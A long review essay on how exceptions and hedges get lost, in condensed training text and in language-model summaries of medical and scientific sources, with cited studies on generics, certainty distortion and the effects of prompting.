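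Condensing text may also make the remaining exceptions easier to learn, if it removes mostly filler. *It's All Training* cites research in which adding seven parts of junk to each part of useful text cut a model's capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20.

Models can sometimes detect unfamiliar subjects. The largest SYNTH model declined to answer about 20% of the subjects in its source articles and 67% of subjects from outside them. This would not help with a missing exception, because if a model had learned about tarvinol but not its exception, the question would contain no unfamiliar name to make the model decline.

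### Training on the output of other models

The second round of condensing in the table represents training on text that other models wrote, which developers already do when they train on web text. Researchers worry that repeating this leads to model collapse, in which models get worse and their output becomes less varied.

Rare statements can disappear this way even if nobody condenses anything. Suppose one text in 10,000 states an obscure exception, and a model that matches this share exactly writes 10,000 new texts. On average, one will include the exception, but there is a 37% chance that none will, and then the next model has nothing to learn it from. A temperature of 0.5 makes this far worse because it squares the model's probabilities, and one in 10,000 squared is one in 100 million. Plain sampling would hardly change the share of a common exception, such as one stated in 60% of texts.

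Kang and colleagues cite an earlier paper which found that even 1% of synthetic text could cause collapse in a small model. In their own experiments, they found no decline with rephrased text, but mixtures with textbook-style text showed the higher loss that the theory of model collapse predicts, especially when there was little training data. This difference makes sense because a rephrased page starts from something a person wrote, whereas their textbooks started from little more than keywords and outlines. However, they trained for only one round, and they measured average loss, which could miss rare exceptions disappearing.

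The usual remedy is to keep human-written text in the training data. If one third of the texts are condensed versions, close to the share that Kang and colleagues found best for rephrased text, the exception appears in 54% of all texts, compared with 42% if every text is condensed. With equal parts of original, once-condensed and twice-condensed text, it appears in 44%, compared with 29% if every text is condensed twice. But this only preserves exceptions that are in the human-written text. If journalists and press officers have already reduced the share of texts with the exception to 30%, adding their articles won't bring it above one half.

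### Experiments that change the evidence

Changing one feature of the training text and leaving the rest alone gives better evidence of cause and effect. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, did this to study verbs that are not normally used in the passive, such as "last". They cut the passive uses of "drop", a verb that is normally used in the passive, from 1,146 to 18, so that its ratio of passive to active uses matched that of "last". They made twelve such changes with different pairs of verbs and trained five models on each altered text.

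In all twelve cases, the models scored the passive of the altered verb as less acceptable than before, while their scores for other verbs didn't change significantly. So the frequency of a pattern in the training text affects what a model learns. But even after losing 98% of its passives, "drop" didn't become as unacceptable in the passive as "last". Leong and Linzen conclude that the models also use a verb's meaning, in particular whether it describes an action that changes something.

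The calculation with q and s is too simple because models also learn from similar cases, which can help or hurt them in learning an exception. A model may guess the tarvinol exception from similar drugs that share it, but if those drugs follow the rule, what the model has learned about them will push it toward applying the rule to tarvinol.

Other experiments vary how much a model should trust a statement, which is closer to what a hedge does. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes one. The researchers gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with a set of questions and answers about the aliases, while those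 with the second never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements with the same tags but no questions.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had the reliable tag. The difference was small but significant, and it was greater in larger models. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of statement equally well, so it could store two sentences equally well and still rely on one more than the other. "May" could work like the other tag. If the rest of the training text contradicts claims with "may" more often than claims without it, a model might learn to give them less weight, and an editor who deletes the word would remove that signal.

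Real hedges are much noisier than these tags, though, and the effect shrank when the tags became less reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found one result that doesn't fit this pattern and that they could not explain. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one.

*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar experiment with named sources. Two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots, and the researchers varied how often the rest of the training text agreed with each outlet. The fine-tuned model learned to answer as the more reliable outlet did. A model might likewise come to favor a medical journal over a blog. But a blog post that omits the kidney exception doesn't contradict the journal, so the model would see no disagreement between them.

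Models can also learn hedges from their training text. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* fine-tuned a model on its own answers, with hedges added to match how consistent the answers were. The hedges changed how certain the answers sounded but not what they claimed. In the SYNTH training data, the reasoning before each answer includes symbols for certainty and uncertainty. In three of the four models trained on it, answers were less accurate when the uncertainty symbols dominated. In the largest model, for instance, the accuracy score was 0.41 for these answers and 0.50 for the confident ones.

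Another SYNTH experiment removed the reasoning but kept the questions and answers. The score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by 9.1 points, while recall of facts hardly changed. The removed text also contained logical steps and checks, so the loss of the uncertainty symbols may not have caused the drop. In both cases the hedges describe the model's own doubt, whereas a GRADE hedge describes the evidence.

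### A decisive test

Researchers could test the first two views directly by varying how many texts state an exception and keeping everything else the same. They would need invented rules, so that a model couldn't have learned the exceptions from other text. Some exceptions should follow a familiar pattern, such as not giving a drug to people with kidney disease. Others should be arbitrary, such as a tax exemption for people whose house number ends in 7, so that a model can't predict them from similar rules.

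Each rule might appear in 100 texts, in three versions of the training data:

- **Full:** 60 of the 100 texts state the exception.
- **Condensed:** a model shortens all 100 texts, and 42 still state the exception.
- **Restored:** the texts are the same as in the condensed version, but the researchers put the exception back into the 18 that lost it.

The full and condensed versions also differ in length, style and detail, so a difference in results between them could have many causes. Comparing the condensed and restored versions is more important because they differ only in the exceptions. The researchers should fill any leftover space with unrelated text, since repeating the shorter texts would add mentions of the exceptions.

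They would then train the same base model on each version and give each trained model the recall, mention and application tests. They would also need to include some rules without exceptions, to check whether a model has learned to invent exceptions.

If the first view is right, the model trained on the condensed version will do worse on all three tests, and restoring the exceptions will close the gap. If the second view is right, the condensed text will lower the mention rate but leave recall and application nearly unchanged, because 42 texts are enough to learn from. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with 5 and with 1,000 texts per rule. If recall changes while the share of texts with the exception stays the same, the number of mentions must matter separately. Comparing the same models before and after post-training would then test the third view.

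The number of rules determines how small a difference the test can detect. Suppose the researchers sample one answer per rule, and the true mention rates are 60% and 42%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, they need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.42 × 0.58) / (0.60 − 0.42)² ≈ 117

independent rules in each group. Ten questions about the same rule don't count as ten rules. Lee and colleagues had 6,435 questions about stated facts, but these came from only 36 documents.

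A test of this size could easily miss a smaller effect. Even if it found no difference, the true difference could be as large as 13 percentage points in either direction. If developers mixed one third condensed text with two thirds original text, the share would fall only from 60% to 54%, and detecting that drop would take about 1,060 rules per group. This is feasible because a program can generate invented rules with little effort.

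Choosing a realistic value for s would be harder. The 0.7 used here is invented, and the real figure probably varies with the rewriting model, the prompt and the kind of caveat. Researchers can measure it without training a model, by giving rewriting models texts with known exceptions and counting how many remain in the rewrites.

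## Do models read a general statement as having no exceptions?

Condensed text does less harm if a model supplies the missing exceptions itself. People often do this, as when they read "birds fly" and don't conclude that penguins fly. A model that read "tarvinol lowers the risk of stroke" in the same way would not assume that the drug works for every patient.

### What a generic leaves open

A reader can't tell from the wording of a generic alone how many exceptions to expect. "Birds fly" holds for most birds. "Ducks lay eggs" is just as acceptable, although it holds only for fertile adult females, a minority of ducks. Many people accept "pit bulls attack children", which is true of very few pit bulls, perhaps because the behavior is dangerous. "Canadians are right-handed" sounds false, though most Canadians are. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large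 Language Models*, use examples like these to show that the truth of a generic doesn't depend simply on whether it holds for most members of the group. Some generics, such as "squares have four sides", have no exceptions.

A statement with "all" is much easier to refute than a generic one. Clelland and Haigh (2025) point out in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* that one woman who has a caesarean section disproves "all women give birth vaginally" but not "women give birth vaginally". They also note that people accept generics on little evidence. Generics are risky in medicine because they are both easy to accept and hard to refute.

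Language models are trained on far more generics than statements with "all". To build *MGEN*, a dataset of general statements, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2025) searched about a quarter of a large pretraining corpus. They found 3.18 million generics and about 83,000 general statements with "all", a ratio of 38 to 1. General statements with "all", "most", "some", "usually" or one of seven similar words totaled fewer than a million. These counts are too low because the search covered only sentences that begin with the general statement, but even they give a model plenty of text from which to learn how people use generics.

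### What should survive a new fact

Default reasoning means applying a rule unless something shows that the case is an exception. Suppose a reader knows that birds fly, that birds have feathers and that Tweety is a bird. They can conclude that Tweety flies and has feathers, but may have to give up one of these conclusions after learning more.

| New fact | "Tweety flies" | "Tweety has feathers" |
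|---|---|---|
| Tweety is a sparrow | survives | survives |
| Polly, another bird, can't fly | survives | survives |
| Tweety is a penguin, and penguins don't fly | gives way to "Tweety doesn't fly" | survives |
| Tweety can't fly | gives way to the new fact | survives |

In the third row, the rule about penguins overrides the rule about birds because it is more specific. The conclusion that Tweety has feathers still holds, because an exception to one rule is not an exception to every rule. People don't always reason this way. Kirkpatrick and Sterken cite experiments in which participants hesitated to apply a rule to an individual who was already an exception to another rule.

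Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 patterns of this kind, with 20 examples of each. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether one can reasonably infer that David has a tail if dogs have a tail and David is a dog. On the 15 patterns with uncontroversial answers, Claude 3 Opus got 96.5% right and GPT-4 got 93.5%. Seven models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and three scored well below it. The models' answers followed nearly the same pattern (a correlation of 0.95) when the researchers replaced familiar kinds with invented ones, such as "zarpies", so the better models were not just recalling facts about dogs.

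On average, the 28 models correctly declined to infer that Tweety flies in 87% of cases where the text said outright that he doesn't. They got only 59% of questions right when the exception was about a different individual. In one example, heavy blocks are on the table, blocks A and B are heavy, and A is not on the table. The models should still infer that B is on the table. Weaker models, at least, let one exception block the rule for unrelated cases. With tarvinol, that would mean withholding the drug from a healthy patient after reading that it harmed another.

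Asking the models to reason step by step often made them less accurate. Models that had scored above 75% dropped by 11 points on average, though both versions of GPT-4o improved. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the wrong answers of three models and found that some treated an exception as proof that the generic was false, while others required strict logical proof where a reasonable guess was enough. All these models are several generations old, and newer ones may well do better.

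### "Birds fly" and "all birds fly"

People sometimes confuse a generic such as "ducks lay eggs" with the matching "all" statement. *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which people accepted "all ducks lay eggs" about half the time. People who had just judged that male ducks don't lay eggs still accepted it nearly 20% of the time.

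Allaway and colleagues looked for the same error in four language models. They gave the models more than 10,000 generics about animals with the first word left blank, as in "___ birds can fly", and each model had to name the five best words to fill the blank. They counted an overgeneralization whenever "all" or "every" was among the five. The rate ranged from under 10% of generics to over 90%, depending on the model and prompt. This is a harsh standard, because a model that lists "most", "many", "some", "nearly all" and "all" fails it.

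When the prompt also included an exception, such as "penguins cannot fly", GPT-4 chose "all" or "every" much less often, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose them more often. GPT-4 also suggested many limits of its own, such as "only female" and "only fertile", which is close to supplying the missing exception.

In a second test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged pairs of statements separately, such as "all birds can fly" and "penguins cannot fly". For 71% of the generics, they rejected the "all" statement and accepted the exception. Calculating roughly from the reported figures, they accepted both for about a quarter of the generics, even though the exception disproves the "all" statement. So a model can pass a recall test for an exception and still fail to use it when judging the rule.

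Kirkpatrick and Sterken looked for the same confusion in questions about strict logic. If cats are cute and Chuck is a cat, it does not follow deductively that Chuck is cute, because he might be an exception. It does follow if *all* cats are cute. The 28 models answered "yes" to about 75% of questions of this form, both with the generic and with "all". When asked only whether the conclusion was reasonable, they answered "yes" to 80%, so the word "deductively" made little difference. Many of the models may simply have been inclined to say "yes", so the matching rates may not show that they treat the generic and "all" alike.

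Yes-or-no answers can also hide a difference. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 after "all cats" and 0.80 after "cats" treats the two statements differently, but it will usually answer "yes" to both. Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, measured models' probabilities directly. They repeated an experiment in which children aged four and older, and adults, learned that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" had an unfamiliar property, then said whether a particular bear had it. People extended the property most readily after "all bears", less readily after the generic "bears" and least readily after "some bears".

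The models were vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Padmanabhan and colleagues first checked that each model could identify the animals and objects in the pictures and interpret "all" and "some" correctly. Only two of ten passed, both from the Qwen3-VL family. Several of the others often rejected the statement that all the blocks on a table were red when all 20 were. Such a model might reject "all birds fly" because it tends to reject statements containing "all", rather than because it has learned that penguins don't fly.

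The two remaining models answered 72,000 questions about 100 kinds of animals and objects, using invented properties such as having "the T9 hormone". Both showed the same order as people, with or without a picture. The larger model's middle layers also grouped "every bear" with "all bears" and "a bear" with "bears", which suggests that the model had learned something about meaning as well as the particular words. These results may not hold for other models, since both were small and from one family, but they show that a model can treat a generic as weaker than an "all" statement even when it knows nothing about the property.

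Results on naturally occurring text are more mixed. In *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024) put "all", "most" or "some" in front of real generics and checked which word made the rest of the sentence most predictable to three Mistral models. "All" and "most" each fitted best for about 40% of the sentences, and "some" for about 18%. "All" is a correct fit for statements without exceptions, such as "beetles are insects". Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues suspect that the models overgeneralize in some of the other cases, but they would need more detailed human labels to tell.

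### Why models accept a generic

A model could accept "tarvinol lowers the risk of stroke" because the drug works in most patients, because few other drugs do this, or because it judges the statement to be true. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared such reasons in twelve models, using 84 generic statements from an earlier study of people and 732 from real text.

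The earlier study had derived a formula for how acceptable people find a generic about a feature, on a scale from −3 to 3:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

P is prevalence, the percentage chance that a member of the kind has the property. C is cue validity, which measures how strongly the property points to that kind, on a scale from −3 to 3. Suppose half of all lions have manes and half are male, so P is 50 for both. A mane is a good sign that an animal is a lion, so C might be 2, which gives A = 1.5. Being male is a poor sign, so C might be −2, which gives A = −1.1. The formula therefore correctly predicts that people accept "lions have manes" and reject "lions are male".

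The models weighed prevalence and cue validity in much the same way, though less clearly. They also favored properties that are characteristic of a kind, and most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed". Danger made little difference to whether they accepted a statement, even though they identified carrying malaria as a striking thing to say about mosquitoes. Their ratings depended most on whether they judged a statement to be factually accurate. Abassy and colleagues also altered the internal activity associated with each factor in six smaller models. In five of them, altering the activity associated with judged accuracy changed the ratings most.

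But a reader's acceptance of a rule is very weak evidence about whether they know its exceptions. If C is −2, because many drugs prevent strokes, the formula gives A = 1.75 when tarvinol works in 98% of patients and A = 1.87 when it works in all of them. A difference of 0.12 on a six-point scale is too small to show whether a reader has allowed for the kidney exception.

Another factor, overreach, is closer to a missing caveat. Abassy and colleagues measured it by asking the models whether each statement claimed more than was warranted. Some models, mainly the larger ones, were less likely to accept a generic they had rated high on overreach, mostly when the sentence came from real text. In several models, the overreach rating made no difference after accounting for judged accuracy. A shortened medical rule can be accurate as a generic and still claim too much about some patients, so a model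 that relies mostly on accuracy may accept it.

### Who reads scientific generics most broadly

*Generics in science communication* compared how 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 read research findings. The researchers took 18 conclusions from leading psychology and medical journals, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Each person saw six as generics, six in the past tense and six with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). They rated on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied, from only the people studied to all people, and how credible it was.

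The table shows how ratings of the generics differed from those of laypeople. Positive numbers mean a broader reading or greater credibility.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| Laypeople | 0 | 0 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |

Both models read the generics more broadly than any of these groups of people, and DeepSeek differed from the biomedical researchers by a full point. A researcher who writes "statins reduce cardiovascular events" with unstated limits in mind can expect a model to read it more broadly than a colleague would.

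The researchers had predicted that laypeople would read the conclusions most broadly. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, so the researchers suggest that knowledge of a field matters more than education. The evidence for this is thin, because the groups of other experts were smaller than the study's own calculation required, and the other scientists' ratings were also 0.23 lower than those of laypeople.

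People and models together rated hedged conclusions 0.30 lower than generics on how widely they applied. The models responded to hedges about as much as laypeople did, so deleting "might" or "the study suggests" will probably make a model read the claim more broadly. The past tense is a less effective signal that a claim is limited. When "reduce" became "reduced", psychologists lowered their ratings by 0.49 more than laypeople did, while the two models adjusted theirs less than laypeople did.

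These ratings have no right answer, so a broad reading isn't always a mistake. Some of the 18 findings may well hold for nearly everyone. The researchers also treated each of 50 chats with a model as a separate participant, but 50 chats with one model are much more alike than 50 people. The results describe two models, and repeating the chats tells us little about other models.

When asked how to word a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the plain generic in 52% of its answers, often because it sounded confident and direct. Only 6% of people chose the generic, and DeepSeek usually preferred "the study suggests". ChatGPT-5's preference might help explain why models often turn qualified findings into generics when they summarize.

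### Exceptions that a reader has to know

A reader can allow for exceptions to a general statement without knowing what they are. Someone who has never heard of penguins, for example, can guess that some birds don't fly, but not which ones. The collections of everyday knowledge that researchers built for AI systems are little help in identifying exceptions, because they contain many general statements like "birds fly" and rarely list the birds that don't.

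Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Penguins Don't Fly*, tried to fill this gap automatically. They used GPT-2 to write sentences that fitted logical templates, and trained classifiers to remove the false and irrelevant ones. They started with 653 generics and obtained 6,297 exceptions and 12,562 confirming examples, such as "owls can fly". Exceptions were much harder to generate, as only 40% of the candidates were true, compared with 71% for confirming examples.

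The total of 6,297 also overstates what the method found. When people checked the five best exceptions for each generic, they judged 62% valid. Allaway and colleagues also use "exception" in a broader sense than usual. They count "stars produce light" as an exception to "stars produce radiation", because it shows that stars don't produce *only* radiation. In a comparison of templates, 1,312 of 1,385 exceptions were of this kind. Only 73 denied the rule for some class of cases, as "penguins can't fly" does, and people judged about 40% of those valid. One useful result was that a bottle of liquid bleach should not be used to whiten teeth, although some bleaches may be.

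In the 2024 study, Allaway and colleagues asked GPT-3 directly for birds that can't fly and for situations in which birds can't fly. GPT-3 answered the second question with examples such as birds with a broken wing. A model can work out this kind of exception from how flight works, without having read it. Across the animal generics, about 63% of the ten highest-ranked exceptions for each statement came from this kind of reasoning.

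A model can work out some specialist exceptions in the same way. The kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so a model with medical knowledge might suspect that tarvinol is dangerous in severe kidney disease. But the same reasoning would lead it to withhold the drug from patients on dialysis, who do benefit. The exception for dialysis patients depends on a trial result that the model can't deduce. Exceptions to tax rules are often even harder to work out, because a legislature can exempt people who moved before a certain date for reasons unrelated to the purpose of the tax.

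The everyday examples also have more familiar subjects than specialist rules do. Models agreed closely about prevalence in the 84 textbook generics that Abassy and colleagues used, with an average correlation of 0.92 between models. The average correlation was only 0.57 for the generics from real text, which included technical statements such as "rabbits are hind gut fermenters". Unfamiliar subjects may explain part of the drop. However, the textbook set deliberately included absurd reversals such as "mammals are dogs", and a high correlation is easier to reach when statements range from obviously true to obviously false.

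So only some of the results are likely to carry over to specialist rules. In the tests with zarpies and invented hormones, models could reason about exceptions to unfamiliar rules when the text stated those exceptions, and some models treated an unfamiliar generic statement more cautiously than an "all" statement. The tests don't show that a model can find an exception it has never learned when the text omits it.

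Caution alone doesn't protect the patients who need the exception. Suppose a model reads the tarvinol rule as "about 98% of patients benefit" but has no idea who the other 2% are. If each patient who benefits gains 1 unit of health and each exceptional patient loses H units, giving the drug to everyone produces an average gain of

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × H

which is positive as long as H is below 49. Up to that point the model should recommend the drug to everyone, including people with severe kidney disease, just as it would if it believed the rule had no exceptions. Above that point it should recommend the drug to nobody, which denies it to the 98% who would benefit.

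Caution helps more if it leads the model to ask about other illnesses or look up the drug's label before answering. These studies of generics collected ratings, single words or yes-or-no answers, so they didn't test whether a model that expects exceptions would look for them.

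## Are caveats dropped when the source is in front of the model?

When a user pastes a paper into a chatbot and asks for a summary, the model's input includes any caveats in the paper. If the summary leaves one out, missing knowledge can't be the reason. Three studies measured how often this happens, using medical and scientific papers, single sentences and hospital notes.

### Broader claims in summaries

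Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and some also summarized 100 full medical articles. Two researchers marked a text as generalized if its conclusions included a generic claim, a finding in the present tense or a recommendation. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* illustrates the change of tense with "The treatment was effective in this study" becoming "The treatment is effective".

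The models often dropped scope limits. One abstract reported that two stated doses of the drug dulaglutide worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 wrote that the drug is effective and safe for such patients, omitting the doses and the 26 weeks.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalized conclusion. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, DeepSeek wrote a generalized conclusion for 46 of the 100, ChatGPT-4o for 65 and Llama 3.3 for 89. Peters and Chin-Yee subtract the original 20 to get an overgeneralization rate, which ranged from 26% to 73% for these models across three prompts. This understates the problem, because only the other 80 abstracts had limits that a summary could drop. With the simple prompt, Llama 3.3 broadened the conclusions of 71 of those 80, or 89%.

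Claude models' summaries were closest to the originals overall, but the newest Claude model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not stand out. It wrote 40 generalized conclusions, and ChatGPT-4.5 wrote 41. Peters and Chin-Yee found that, of the two, only ChatGPT-4.5 differed significantly from the abstracts, but a gap of one summary in a hundred is no reason to prefer either model.

For the full articles, they compared three models with experts who had summarized the same studies for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. These experts were a stricter standard than press officers, who exaggerate more freely, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. The models' summaries were more likely than the experts' to be generalized, with a pooled odds ratio of 4.85. If the experts generalized in 20% of summaries, that ratio would put the models at about 55%, which is less than three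 times as often. The odds ratio varied widely between models, from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to 29 for DeepSeek.

### More certainty in single sentences

Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the broadened claims were still hedged with words such as "may" or "suggests". In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at expressed certainty separately from scope. They gave five models 397 single-sentence scientific findings to paraphrase or rewrite in the style of *The New York Times*, and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports to paraphrase or simplify for patients.

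For each pair of sentences, the quantity of interest is

δ = certainty of the rewrite − certainty of the source

and the distortion rate is the share of pairs where δ is not zero. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared the two sentences without knowing which was the original. It did this twice, with the order reversed, and pairs where the two answers pointed in opposite directions counted as ties. The table shows the distortion rates.

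| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, news style | X-ray sentences, paraphrased | X-ray sentences, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

The rates, averaged over the four tasks, range from 30% for GPT-5.4 nano to 49% for Llama 3.3. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often on scientific findings, and Llama 3.3 lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it.

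The models changed the certainty of hedged findings most often. Four of the five made 50 to 75% of the least certain findings sound more certain, while they weakened 20 to 50% of the most certain ones. One paraphrase said that a happiness response "is" strongest at the birth of a first child, where the original said it "may be" strongest then.

Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they agree with, and found no meaningful correlation between a model's agreement with a finding and the direction of the change in certainty. Shortening explains part of the effect, since shorter rewrites were more likely to gain certainty. But among news rewrites within one word of the original length, about half of the outputs from several models still sounded more certain than the source.

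By the same measure, human-written news reports of the same findings differed in certainty from the original only 23.9% of the time, which weakens another possible explanation, that models learned the habit from science journalism. The comparison is rough because the journalists weren't following the same instructions.

The changes can also build up when models paraphrase their own paraphrases. Most of the distortion in scientific findings came in the first round, but in X-ray sentences it kept growing. The share of X-ray sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. One statement that there "could be" tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and later "are present". The X-ray sentences started with about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific findings, so they may have had more hedges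 left to lose after the first round.

Changes in certainty were less common in longer texts but more one-sided. When models paraphrased or summarized 500 academic abstracts, 15 to 25% of the claims that could be matched to the source changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Belem and colleagues haven't checked these results against human judgments.

### Doubtful diagnoses in hospital notes

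In a hospital note, "possible pneumonia" may lead to another scan, while "pneumonia" may lead to treatment. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested whether models preserve this difference. They extracted 9,184 pairs from 1,200 clinical documents, each matching a medical term with a phrase such as "likely" or "cannot exclude", and sorted the phrases into five levels of certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b then wrote two summaries of each document, a handoff summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient.

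Du and colleagues ran each task with a plain prompt and with a guarded one. The guarded prompt contained an instruction to add nothing to the source and the sentence "Do not convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements". The table covers only terms that the model's text still mentioned. "Level kept" means the certainty level matched the source's, and "made definite" means the limiting phrase had disappeared.

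| Task and model | Level kept, plain | Level kept, guarded | Made definite, plain | Made definite, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.3% | 62.5% | 41.9% | 24.6% |
| Handoff, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 62.5% | 38.1% | 23.6% |
| Handoff, gpt-oss-120b | 44.4% | 56.2% | 37.9% | 29.3% |
| Patient, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.6% | 43.4% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| Patient, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 46.1% | 42.7% | 37.0% |
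| Patient, gpt-oss-120b | 37.8% | 47.7% | 42.8% | 34.4% |

With the plain prompt, every model kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and made about two in five terms definite. They rarely added hedging (around 2% of terms or less). The versions for patients were worse than the handoff summaries, and patients are the least able to notice that a "possible" is missing.

These figures are hard to interpret because 3,233 of the 9,184 pairs are firm negatives such as "no" or "denies", which express no doubt. Du and colleagues report one rate for all five levels, so the rate for real doubts could be quite different. If firm negatives were as common among the terms that Gemini 2.5 Flash kept in its handoff summaries as in the whole set, the model preserved between about 16% of the real doubts (if it preserved every firm negative) and about 70% (if it preserved none). The true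 figure is probably in the lower part of that range, because dropping the "no" from "no pneumonia" reverses the finding, and models are unlikely to do that often.

Errors in the marking could have the opposite effect, because a model may be counted as dropping a doubt that was never in the note. Software extracted the pairs, and two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 82% correct on average.

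The earlier calculation about condensed training text assumed that 70% of exceptions survive each round. For hedges, 70% is the highest survival rate consistent with the results from these handoff summaries.

Gemini 2.5 Flash could usually recognize the doubts it failed to preserve. When Du and colleagues gave it definitions of the five levels and asked it to classify 500 phrases, it got 78% right. It did best on firm negatives and worst on "possible", which it sometimes confused with neighboring levels. They conclude that the model has more trouble prioritizing hedges while writing a short, fluent text than understanding them. This fits the third view, that models have the caveat but leave it out. But all three studies tested only finished assistants, so researchers would need to give a base model the same rewriting tasks before attributing the omissions to post-training.

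### Whether instructions help

When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with the simple prompt. A third prompt, which told the models to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference overall. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion. Of the abstracts themselves, 20 had one.

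| Model | Simple prompt | Step by step | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant immediately think of one. A simpler explanation is that the prompt didn't mention scope. Abassy and colleagues found that models tend to accept a generic when they rate it as factually accurate, so a model that rates "dulaglutide is effective" as accurate would tend to leave it unchanged. This would explain why the prompt failed to help, but not why DeepSeek's total nearly doubled.

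Instructions that name the problem work better. The guarded prompt of Du and colleagues is one example. Belem and colleagues tested three more, which told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty. Together these reduced distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases of scientific findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewrites, averaged over five models. Only the instruction about certainty removed the bias toward overconfidence. In paraphrases, increases and decreases in certainty became equally common, but about two in five rewrites still differed in certainty from the source. Across a thousand summaries, the average certainty might then be about right, but any single summary could still overstate or understate it.

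In both studies, the instruction about hedges was given alongside others. The guarded prompt also told the models to preserve the level of detail, and the share of marked terms in Claude Haiku 4.5's handoff summaries rose from 55% to 68%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more detailed summaries rather than closer attention to hedges.

Models follow some other instructions about a source almost perfectly. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested questions that the supplied material answered only in part. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover. Adding one sentence that told it to stay within the material reduced this to zero. Under the guarded prompt, however, the same model still made a quarter of the terms definite in handoff summaries. A one-line instruction does less for hedges, probably because the model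 has to preserve a claim's strength each time it rewords it, whereas leaving out an unsupported fact is a single decision.

Peters and Chin-Yee also recommend that developers' software add an instruction to report results in the past tense, but they didn't test this. The instruction would almost certainly lower their count, because the count includes present-tense findings, but a past-tense summary can still leave out the doses and the 26 weeks.

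A more promising approach is to check each rewrite against its source. Belem and colleagues propose generating several versions and rejecting those that change how certain the claim is. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized the right level of certainty in 78% of cases, so such a checker could catch many changes, but it would make the most mistakes with words like "possible".

### Temperature

The two studies that tested temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely word, seem to contradict each other. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to 0, because the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding, equivalent to a temperature of 0, increased distortion by 9 to 20% compared with a temperature of 1, depending on the model. It did so mostly by adding certainty.

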